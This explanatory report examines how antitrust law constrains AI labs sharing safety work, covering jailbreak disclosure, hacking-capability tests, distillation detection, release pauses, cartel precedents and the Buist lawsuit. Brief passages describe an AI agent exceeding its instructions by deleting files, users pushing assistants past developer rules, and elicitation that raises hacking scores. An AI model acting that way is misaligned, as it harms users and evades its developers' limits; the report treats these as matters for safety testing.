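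The labs may have good reason to agree on when to publish. If Lab A published the attack immediately, criminals could use it before Lab B had finished a fix. The labs can promise to keep the details private for, say, 30 days, or until someone else makes them public. That promise covers publication of the attack and should not stop any lab from fixing its model sooner, withdrawing it or warning its own customers.

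The minutes cite the document describing the attack by number and omit the attack's wording, so that people who read the minutes can't use it. The most likely mistake is for an engineer to reassure the group that "the new version isn't affected", which reveals to two rivals that a new version exists and has already been tested. The chair should then stop the discussion, and counsel should find out who heard the remark.

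This item passes the protocol with little loss to the research. Researchers get the attack, the test and each lab's result, nearly everything they need to start work. They may lose the chance to design a fix together, but three separate fixes can be safer than one, because an attacker who gets past a shared filter can get past it at every lab that uses it.

### The test method

A test can seriously understate what a model can do. Suppose Lab B's released model solves 12 of 60 hacking tasks when researchers simply ask it to. With better software tools and several attempts at each task, it solves 27. After Lab B gives it extra training on similar tasks, it solves 36. An attacker with time and money could take some of the same steps, so the lowest score understates the risk.

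The 2025 exercise ran into the same problem. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations, and Bowman and colleagues thought the software was almost certainly the cause. The software also failed to preserve a model's hidden reasoning between steps, which may have held back o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI said that differences in access and familiarity made exact comparisons difficult, and recommended more standard test software. Rivals therefore have a real safety reason to tell each other how to get the best performance from their models.

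The same knowledge is commercially valuable. Lab B's better test setup mainly helps a model use tools well and recover from mistakes, which customers need from a model that repairs their software. The extra training is even more valuable, because tasks that teach a model to find weaknesses in code can also teach it to write better code.

Counsel can allow the tools and the repeated attempts, because these are part of a test procedure and work on any released model. The extra training is a training method, which the clause excludes, but leaving it out could make the test underestimate a model's abilities. Suppose Lab C runs the approved version and its own model solves 24 tasks, below the 30 at which Lab C would add safeguards. If the extra training helped that model in the same proportion as it helped Lab B's, the score would be 32, and Lab C would have wrongly concluded from the approved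 test that its model was below the threshold.

One option is to put the extra training step in a restricted appendix. Counsel for every lab could amend the clause to let clean teams see it. Lab C's clean team would apply the step to Lab C's model and report only the final score to managers. But the clean team would then know a training method that its colleagues in product development would want.

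Lab B could instead teach the method to an outside testing organization, which would apply it inside Lab C and report a score. Labs already give outside evaluators such access in other projects. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that can include source code, training data and checkpoints, and Apollo will see some unreleased models. Anthropic is giving six METR employees access close to that of its own risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

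Anthropic's terms also offer a model for redaction. Its staff may discuss almost everything with METR except user data, legal material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic cannot forbid METR to publish, but can ask it to redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance. Labs in a joint project could copy this, because it is hard to hide a bad score with exclusions chosen before anyone sees the results. They would also need categories for release dates and training schedules, especially since METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

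Lab B could also publish the method. Bowman and colleagues expect close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because it takes a lot of organizing, and they think openly releasing test materials is a better way to reach more developers. Publication would also keep three large labs from sharing an advantage that smaller rivals lack. For hacking tests it has an obvious drawback, since instructions for getting the most dangerous performance out of a model would also help attackers.

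### The training method

Lab A's training method poses a harder problem because it is both the safety finding and the secret. Suppose the method makes an AI agent less likely to exceed its instructions by doing something the user plainly did not want, such as deleting files when asked to tidy a folder. This makes the agent both safer and easier to sell, and Lab A may have spent a year developing the method.

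The scope clause excludes training methods, so counsel replace the item with a test of the behavior. The new item fits the project's purpose because a business may forbid its AI assistant to help with hacking, and a user may try to persuade it to help anyway. OpenAI ran similar tests on Claude in 2025, replaying conversations in which human testers had pushed OpenAI's own models to break a developer's rules. Labs can compare scores on such a test without disclosing how they trained their models.

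The researchers learn which released model is best at following instructions, but not why. If Lab A's scores are far ahead, a researcher from Lab B will want to ask what data Lab A used, and counsel will stop the question. Losing that answer is worse than leaving a step out of a test, because the other labs cannot make their models safer just by measuring them.

Lab A can also share the recipe by publishing it, which requires no agreement with anyone and lets every developer use it. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale in its 2025 report, which credited part of GPT-5's improvement to a named training technique once the model was on sale. Lab A can instead license the recipe to other companies, each of which negotiates separately. Or the labs can develop the recipe together in a separate research venture with its own scope statement, staff and government notification.

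In a separate venture, each lab must remain free to use the result, reject it or build something better. If all three promised to adopt the method on the same day, each would lose a reason to move first. Promising not to advertise it would be worse, because customers would not learn which models had it. Lab A will probably also expect something in return. If the largest labs regularly swap their best methods, each has less to gain from inventing the next one.

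Felstead argues that collaboration on safety need not make the labs' products alike, because the labs would still compete on their particular strengths. His argument is more convincing for sharing tests and accident reports than for sharing training methods. A training method is often a lab's particular strength, and three labs that share one must find something else to compete on. They may well find it, but their lawyers would have to explain what it is.

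The attendance rules allow the people who train models to attend the rewritten item, since it concerns only released models and a shared test. But they are also the people most likely to ask about the recipe, so counsel may prefer to keep them out and send them the scores afterward.

### The release delay

Counsel should not try to rewrite the question of whether every lab should wait. Researchers could suggest gentler wording, but each version would lead to the same conversation:

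| Suggested wording | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| "Best practice on release timing" | The labs would still leave with a shared idea of when to release |
| "Minimum testing period before launch" | A common minimum delays every lab that would have finished sooner |
| "Next steps at each lab" | Each lab would reveal its plans, and the others could match them |
| "Hypothetical: what if a model failed this test?" | The answer would describe a real model a few weeks later |

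Participants can still discuss Lab C's score, which concerns a released model, as a separate agenda item. They can check whether a software error inflated it, whether the model had seen the questions before, and whether other released models do as well on the same test. Each lab can then run the test privately on its own unreleased models and decide alone what to do. If Lab C delays its next model, it can announce the decision to its customers and record its reasons in its own files.

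A joint delay limits output, and the Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits under the per se rule. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek report on the September talks, mentions lawyers' warnings that coordination among the large labs could count as an output restriction.

A more carefully planned delay would be easier to challenge under antitrust law. Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, has argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which would make three sensible agenda items. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but would also prove that an agreement exists and what its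 terms are. An agenda detailed enough to be useful would therefore resemble a draft contract, while a vague one would let a plaintiff argue about what the labs had agreed.

Felstead, however, thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product. But Lab C's lawyer has to give advice before any court has decided this, and must weigh the possibility of winning against years of litigation.

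Leaving each lab to decide alone also has a drawback. If Lab C waits and Labs A and B do not, Lab C loses customers and the public gains little, since two similar models go on sale anyway. The Anthropic Institute wrote of pauses generally that one company stopping "would change who the front-runner is". It also said that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A lab can hold that view, but its researchers cannot raise it at a project meeting and ask who else agrees.

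OpenAI's charter contains an older promise that raises the same difficulty. The company says that if a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it, and that it will work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". Felstead thinks a promise simply to stop competing may be a unilateral act. Helping the other project would presumably need its consent, though, and a court might then find an agreement to restrict output. Working out the details at a joint safety meeting would bring the promise much closer to being such an agreement.

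A statute requiring developers to stop at a danger threshold would be a cleaner solution, because they would not need to agree among themselves. Felstead also suggests that Congress could amend the NCRPA to cover limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, under a public, time-limited process. InfoCom describes a Senate proposal, still in preparation in September, that would give the commerce secretary power to test new models for safety before release. If such a law also let officials hold back a model that failed, the labs would not need to discuss a common response. However, President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown.

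The same question could also come up in a standards body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one for AI safety, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees that its creation could not depend on the US government taking the lead (BusinessToday). Such a body could publish a procedure that any developer may use to measure a model's hacking ability. But a standard telling members not to release a model until the others were satisfied would be a more official version of the struck agenda item.

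### Sharing about distillation

Distillation, or copying a model by training another one on its answers, is a real case that falls between the jailbreak and the release delay. The copy can be much cheaper to build than the original, and it may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

The three labs that were comparing signs of it through the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026 were unsure how much they could lawfully share and indicated that clearer rules would help them do more, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). ICLE is a research organization that has asked the antitrust agencies for new guidelines.

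The labs have a good reason to share information. Suppose a copier spreads a million questions over 500 accounts at three labs. Each lab sees several hundred thousand questions from accounts that seem unconnected, and may not notice the copying. If Lab A notices that many questions follow one template, it can send the template to the others, who can search their own records for it. This resembles sharing the technical signs of a cyberattack.

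But a cheap copy also takes customers from the labs and pushes prices down, which is good for buyers. When three leading labs work together against copying, they protect both the public from an unsafeguarded model and themselves from a cheaper competitor, and no agenda wording can separate the two effects. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a similar dispute about models that anyone can download. Critics, including David Sacks, argue that safety scrutiny of such models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release theirs. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a campaign against distillation.

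The laws on cyber threats may not settle the matter either. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service from its definition of a cybersecurity threat. A copier may have opened ordinary accounts, paid for them and used the answers in a way the contract forbids, without breaking into anything. Lawyers could disagree about whether the exclusion covers business accounts, which may help explain the companies' uncertainty.

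ICLE proposes separating public information from non-public, competitively sensitive information, and adds that not all commercially relevant information is sensitive enough to raise antitrust concerns. Its example is the Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The sensitive data there included the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay, their discounts and occupancy forecasts. For labs, the closest equivalents would be what a business customer pays for a model, how much it uses and how much it expects to buy next year.

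A question template is also non-public, but it reveals none of those things, so counsel for the three labs can approve sharing it. An account name is harder to approve because it identifies a customer, yet it is often the most useful detail, since a copier expelled by one lab can move to the next. The labs could compare coded versions of payment details, so that each learns only about accounts that also appear in its own records. A lab that found a match would still learn that the customer is buying from a rival.

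A match should also lead only to a lab's own investigation. If Lab A closes an account and the others automatically follow, the customer loses access to all three labs on evidence that two of them never checked. A startup that runs thousands of questions to compare models before buying one might look much like a company trying to copy them. Even large companies can disagree about where benchmarking ends and building a rival product begins, as OpenAI's use of Claude to test GPT-5 shows.

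Counsel should be equally firm about changes to the product. Labs can make copying harder by hiding a model's reasoning text, limiting how many questions a customer may send or shortening the answers, but each of these makes the product less useful to honest customers, including outside safety researchers. One lab may do this on its own and accept the complaints. If all three agreed to do it, a dissatisfied customer could not get a better product from the other two, and the agreement would look much like a joint limit on quality.

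An agenda item such as "templates seen in suspected copying attempts" can be acceptable, with test designers and security staff in the room and the templates in a numbered document. The discussion should stop if anyone names a customer, mentions a price or asks what the others intend to do. Each lab then needs its own written reason for every account it closes, and its customers need a way to appeal to someone who can review the evidence.

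## Where protocols fail: evasion, lawsuits and excess caution

Labs A, B and C in the invented project want to stay within the law, and careful lawyers can catch most of their mistakes. A protocol gives much less protection against participants who intend to collude, or against plaintiffs who build a case on what chief executives publish. Lawyers can also apply it so strictly that they stop research the law allows.

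### False agendas in the lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to pig and poultry feed. In 1991 Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain processor, opened a very large lysine plant in Illinois. Prices collapsed as ADM took customers from Japanese and Korean producers. In June 1992 executives from ADM and its two main Japanese rivals met in Mexico City to discuss raising prices and dividing sales. Two Korean producers joined the scheme. According to the Justice Department, the price rose about 70% in the cartel's first nine months.

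The producers used an association of amino acid manufacturers as cover for their continued meetings and prepared false agendas. The agenda for a Paris meeting that October listed subjects such as environmental protection and animal rights, but the executives discussed prices. Each producer also reported its monthly sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, one of the Japanese companies. A producer that had sold more than its share by the end of the year was supposed to buy lysine from one that had sold less.

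The group's records were better than those honest associations often keep. A lawyer reviewing only the paperwork would have found little to strike, because the topics were specific and unrelated to prices, and the group appeared to have a legitimate purpose.

The lysine cartel ended because Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's lysine business, began cooperating with the FBI in November 1992 and secretly recorded his colleagues and rivals for more than two years. In January 1995 agents filmed the group in an Atlanta hotel during a poultry trade fair, which gave the members an excuse to be in town. ADM pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid $100 million, $70 million for lysine and $30 million for a citric acid cartel whose members had met alongside a European trade association. In 1998 a jury convicted Whitacre and two other ADM executives.

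A good protocol would probably have changed little except where the lysine producers talked. If an outside lawyer had chaired the official meetings, the companies could still have fixed prices in a hotel room afterward. Controls inside ADM had a better chance of stopping the scheme. Whitacre's boss was one of the conspirators, so Whitacre needed a way to report it to someone outside his chain of command. Since 2020, federal law has protected employees from retaliation for reporting criminal antitrust violations.

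Labs can check minutes more easily than the lysine producers' lawyers could, because research leaves records that are tedious to fake. If the minutes record that three labs spent two hours comparing scores on version 3 of a shared test, the project's systems should show who ran that version, when, and on which models. If nobody ran it, counsel should ask what the participants discussed. Such a spot check every few months would take a lawyer and an engineer perhaps a day each time. It would not catch researchers who ran the tests and then agreed on a launch date over dinner.

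### How often cartels involve trade associations

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, reviews decades of research on cartels. In the older counts of US cases, trade associations played some part in roughly 30% to 45% of the conspiracies. One of those counts, by Hay and Kelley (1974), found associations in nearly all the conspiracies with more than fifteen firms. This makes sense, since a large group needs someone to organize meetings and collect figures, while three or four companies can coordinate by phone.

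These figures don't measure how risky it is for a lab to join an association, because they give the share of cartels that used associations rather than the share of associations that become involved in cartels. Suppose a country has 10,000 trade associations and prosecutors uncover 20 cartels a year, eight of which used an association. Associations then appear in 40% of the cartels, but fewer than one association in a thousand was involved in a cartel uncovered that year.

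The samples also contain only the cartels that authorities caught. An association keeps attendance lists and employs staff who can testify, so cartels that use one may be easier to discover. If so, the share of all cartels that use an association is lower than the counts suggest. The share could also be higher, if associations provide a plausible cover story that keeps investigators away. "Involvement" ranges from an association that ran the scheme to one whose annual conference was just a convenient place to meet.

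The counts also do not compare associations that had antitrust rules with those that had none, so they are not evidence of whether protocols work. The finding about large groups may be the most relevant to AI labs. A handful of frontier developers would not need an association to collude, so the absence of one would not show that they aren't colluding.

### What the plaintiffs claim in *Buist v. Anthropic*

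Four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers. They allege that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which made subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan, they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

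The plaintiffs present the agreement almost as a contract. In their account, Amodei's September 12 essay was the offer, and Altman, SpaceXAI's chief executive Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis accepted it by publicly agreeing the same day, as Fortune reports in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They see Lehane's statement that talks had been under way for weeks as confirmation. The plaintiffs have no internal documents, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses, and rely on public statements and press reports, as Stan notes. They treat the deal's openness as a strength, calling it "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public."

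The plaintiffs also use the companies' remarks about antitrust law against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption." The plaintiffs argue that the first remark shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the second shows they meant to go ahead anyway.

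*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes earlier evidence, a statement that senior employees of several labs signed in July 2026. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs say the coordination was already taking shape by then.

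The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their objection that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and the argument lets them avoid disputing whether advanced AI is dangerous.

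### The defense, and where the case stands

The four companies did not immediately comment when the suit became public, and the reported disputes since then have been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, October 27, 2026). The judge denied its request to separate (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, November 16, 2026).

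A company that can send its customers to individual arbitration may escape most of its exposure, because each customer's loss is small. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and slower progress makes the service worth 5% less. She loses $12 a year, or $36 after trebling, which is too little to be worth arbitrating. A class of ten million such subscribers could claim $360 million for each year. Many consumer contracts require individual arbitration, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

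If the case reaches the merits, the companies have several arguments. The posts would need to show a commitment to slow down, not just agreement with an essay. Amodei also said that some steps would need a waiver, which suggests that he was proposing a future arrangement that the law did not yet permit. The Supreme Court protects competitors who jointly petition the government, under a doctrine that began with a 1961 case about railroads lobbying against truckers. That doctrine should cover most of the July statement.

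The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the alleged agreement harmed them. They would need to estimate how good Claude or Gemini would have become by a given month without it, though nobody outside the labs knows what the labs were planning to release. A lab that slowed down could say its own safety incidents were the reason. If all four labs kept releasing models at the same rate as before, subscribers would struggle to show any damages.

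The companies also face pressure from the opposite direction. On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court under the state's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm, and they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

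The two suits are awkward for the defendants but legally consistent. A court order to stop would bind each company without any agreement among them. A joint settlement in which five rivals promised to pause could violate antitrust law, because settling a lawsuit does not exempt competitors from it. The Supreme Court held this for patent settlements in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Labs that want to settle should negotiate separately, and none should make its promise depend on the others.

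### What a protocol could have changed in *Buist*

A protocol for meetings would not have prevented this lawsuit, because the plaintiffs built it on an essay, some social media posts and a press briefing. Companies can still get into antitrust trouble through public statements. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told stock analysts on a call the terms on which his company would end a price war with its only major rival. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, and the company settled in 2006.

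Labs should therefore add a rule about public statements to their protocols. An executive who wants to write about the pace of AI development should first send the draft to antitrust counsel, and should describe only what the company has decided for itself or is asking the government to do. Holland & Knight says a court would see "we will collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The second wording is legally safer only if it accurately describes what the companies do.

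This rule has a drawback. Amodei's essay started a national argument about AI safety, and a version edited by lawyers might not have. A lab can also ask researchers who sign public letters to make clear that they speak for themselves, but it should not try to silence them, particularly when they are asking the government to act.

When companies ask a judge to dismiss a suit early, the judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and does not weigh the companies' minutes of private talks. The minutes could help if the case survives and the companies ask for judgment before trial. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), plaintiffs relying on circumstantial evidence must then show something that tends to rule out independent action.

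The plaintiffs will want to know about the private talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay. Minutes limited to testing and auditing procedures would help the companies answer the suggestion that they used those weeks to plan a slowdown. But if the minutes recorded a discussion of the pace of development, the plaintiffs would have the internal document they lacked when they filed.

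### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body for large brands, created the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. Its members wrote common definitions of categories such as hate speech and terrorism, so that brands and platforms would use the terms the same way. The federation had a competition law policy for its meetings, and GARM described its standards as voluntary.

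In July 2024 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report, *GARM's Harm*, accusing the alliance of organizing boycotts. The staff relied heavily on emails, including one in which an employee of the Danish energy company Ørsted asked GARM's leader for his views on Twitter, now called X, and on a possible boycott by many companies. X sued the federation and several advertisers on August 6, alleging that they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. X had announced a month earlier that it was rejoining GARM.

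Two days after the suit, the federation told its members it was closing GARM. It denied breaking the law but said the allegations had drained the small nonprofit's resources. No court had ruled on the claims. X continued the case after the closure and added more advertisers as defendants in 2025.

The federation's rules covered the obvious danger of members discussing prices or agreeing on spending in a meeting. GARM's trouble came from its subject and its email. A common definition of harmful content leaves each brand free to choose where to advertise. But if the person who maintains the definition also gives members his opinion of a particular platform, the definition starts to look like part of a boycott. A stricter protocol would have required staff to refuse questions about particular platforms and refer each brand to its own lawyers. It would also have required counsel to check correspondence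 between meetings, where an informal tone is most likely to cause trouble.

AI labs could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a researcher at Lab A asks a Frontier Model Forum employee whether other members have cut off a customer they suspect of distillation. Emailing an answer would give a plaintiff the same kind of message that the House staff found. The employee should instead reply that the Forum doesn't discuss members' decisions about customers, and should keep a copy of the reply.

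Better rules might not have saved GARM. The federation closed it because of the expense and distraction, and a lawsuit can cause both even when the defendant has done nothing wrong. Joint safety projects should agree at the start who will pay for lawyers if someone sues. If the labs set up a small separate body to run their tests, they should indemnify it or buy it insurance. Otherwise a plaintiff could shut down the project without proving anything, while the companies that funded it carried on as before.

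### What credit prosecutors give

In the United States, a company's antitrust compliance program can help it even after employees have broken the criminal law. Since 2019 the Antitrust Division has considered such programs when deciding whether to charge a company. It may offer a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it files charges but drops them if the company keeps certain promises.

The Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations*, revised in November 2024, sets out the questions its prosecutors ask. They first ask whether the program addressed and prohibited criminal antitrust violations, whether it detected the violation and led to a prompt report, and how far senior managers were involved. More detailed questions cover training, audits, discipline, confidential reporting, disappearing messages, and the company's use of AI and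 pricing algorithms.

Several of the prosecutors' questions fit joint safety research well. For example, they ask whether a company tracks its employees' contacts with competitors, including attendance at trade association meetings and trade shows. A lab could answer that easily if it kept a roster for every joint project, but not if its researchers joined shared chat channels without telling anyone. Prosecutors also want to see that the company tested its program and revised it based on what it learned, so a protocol that nobody has revised since the first meeting will not impress them much.

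One benefit of an effective compliance program at sentencing is a lower fine range. Suppose a company sold $100 million of products affected by a price-fixing agreement. The federal sentencing guidelines start with 20% of that, or $20 million, and multiply it according to the company's culpability score. With a score of 8, the range is $32 million to $64 million. An effective compliance program takes off three points, which lowers the range to $20 million to $40 million. A company normally loses the reduction if it delayed reporting the offense or if senior managers took part, so companies whose chief executives made the agreement would probably not get it.

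A compliance protocol can earn a company credit for trying to prevent a crime, but it doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), hotels, restaurants and suppliers in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions, and members agreed to favor suppliers who contributed money. A Hilton purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that had not paid, although his managers testified that this violated company policy and that they had told him not to. The appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction because a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, even when they disobey instructions.

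A lab with a good protocol could still violate antitrust law if one research manager privately promised a rival to delay a model. The protocol would help the lab detect the promise, discipline the manager and perhaps become the first company to seek leniency. Leniency is worth far more than the three points that the US Sentencing Guidelines take off a company's culpability score for an effective compliance program. The European Commission does not reduce fines for compliance programs at all, and private plaintiffs in the US can collect triple damages however good the program was.

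### When caution stops lawful work

Lawyers can also fail by refusing too much. They will have to explain approving a meeting that leads to a lawsuit, but if they strike a harmless agenda item, they will probably never hear about the jailbreak that the labs might have fixed a month sooner. They may not even know the item was harmless, for example if they misread "restricting harmful outputs" as an agreement to limit production.

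The evidence that excess caution often stops lawful projects is thin and comes largely from the companies. It is chiefly Anthropic's request for guidance and the labs' reported uncertainty about sharing signs of distillation. ICLE repeated the report about distillation when it argued for new guidelines, so its account is not separate evidence. Felstead's conclusion that legal fear deters joint projects is sensible, but it is an inference. None of this shows how many projects lawyers stopped, or whether those projects were lawful.

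Some of the testimony is about limits on development rather than joint safety research. Amodei's essay, as Holland & Knight quotes it, described some forms of coordination on pacing as "legally challenging". Antitrust law may well forbid agreements to limit development. If fear of a lawsuit stops labs from making them, the law is working as courts intended, whether or not that is good policy. That isn't evidence that the same fear stops labs from comparing jailbreaks.

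Companies that want an exemption also have a reason to exaggerate the antitrust problem, but OpenAI has said that it needs no waiver for safety work. The Forum's agreement and the OpenAI–Anthropic tests both came within nine months after the US agencies withdrew their guidelines, which is some evidence that legal uncertainty was not a serious obstacle. Clearer rules might have led to more projects, but trade secrets and rivalry would also explain why there were so few.

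Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Antitrust Division, and others reply that antitrust law never prohibited real safety research. Past cases give them some support. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over joint work on pollution controls, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and had delayed installing it. The companies settled that year. As in the AdBlue case, the complaint was that companies had held technology back.

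The reply is right about the law on ordinary joint testing, but a lab could still face an expensive lawsuit before a court confirms it. GARM closed before any judge considered whether it had done something wrong, and the *Buist* plaintiffs sued within three days of Lehane's remarks. Those plaintiffs are challenging the slowdown, not the safety tests, but their lawyers may still demand years of messages about the tests to look for signs of it. A small lab might reasonably decide that a joint project is not worth the risk of a private lawsuit, and new guidelines from the agencies would help only a little.

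Excess caution can also create legal risk. The nonprofits that sued in November argue that the labs are not doing enough to prevent harm. If one lab knew of a dangerous flaw in its rivals' released models and said nothing because a lawyer had struck the item from the agenda, people harmed by the flaw would want to see the lawyer's reasons.

Labs could improve the evidence with little effort by logging refusals. Whenever counsel strike an item or reject a project, they would record its general subject, the reason, and whether the problem was the law itself or uncertainty about it. A second lawyer could review the refusals every few months and reopen any that looked too cautious. The detailed reasons would stay within each lab, where privilege can protect them. The Frontier Model Forum could publish yearly totals by category, giving the antitrust agencies better evidence than the companies'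 general complaints for deciding what new guidance should cover.
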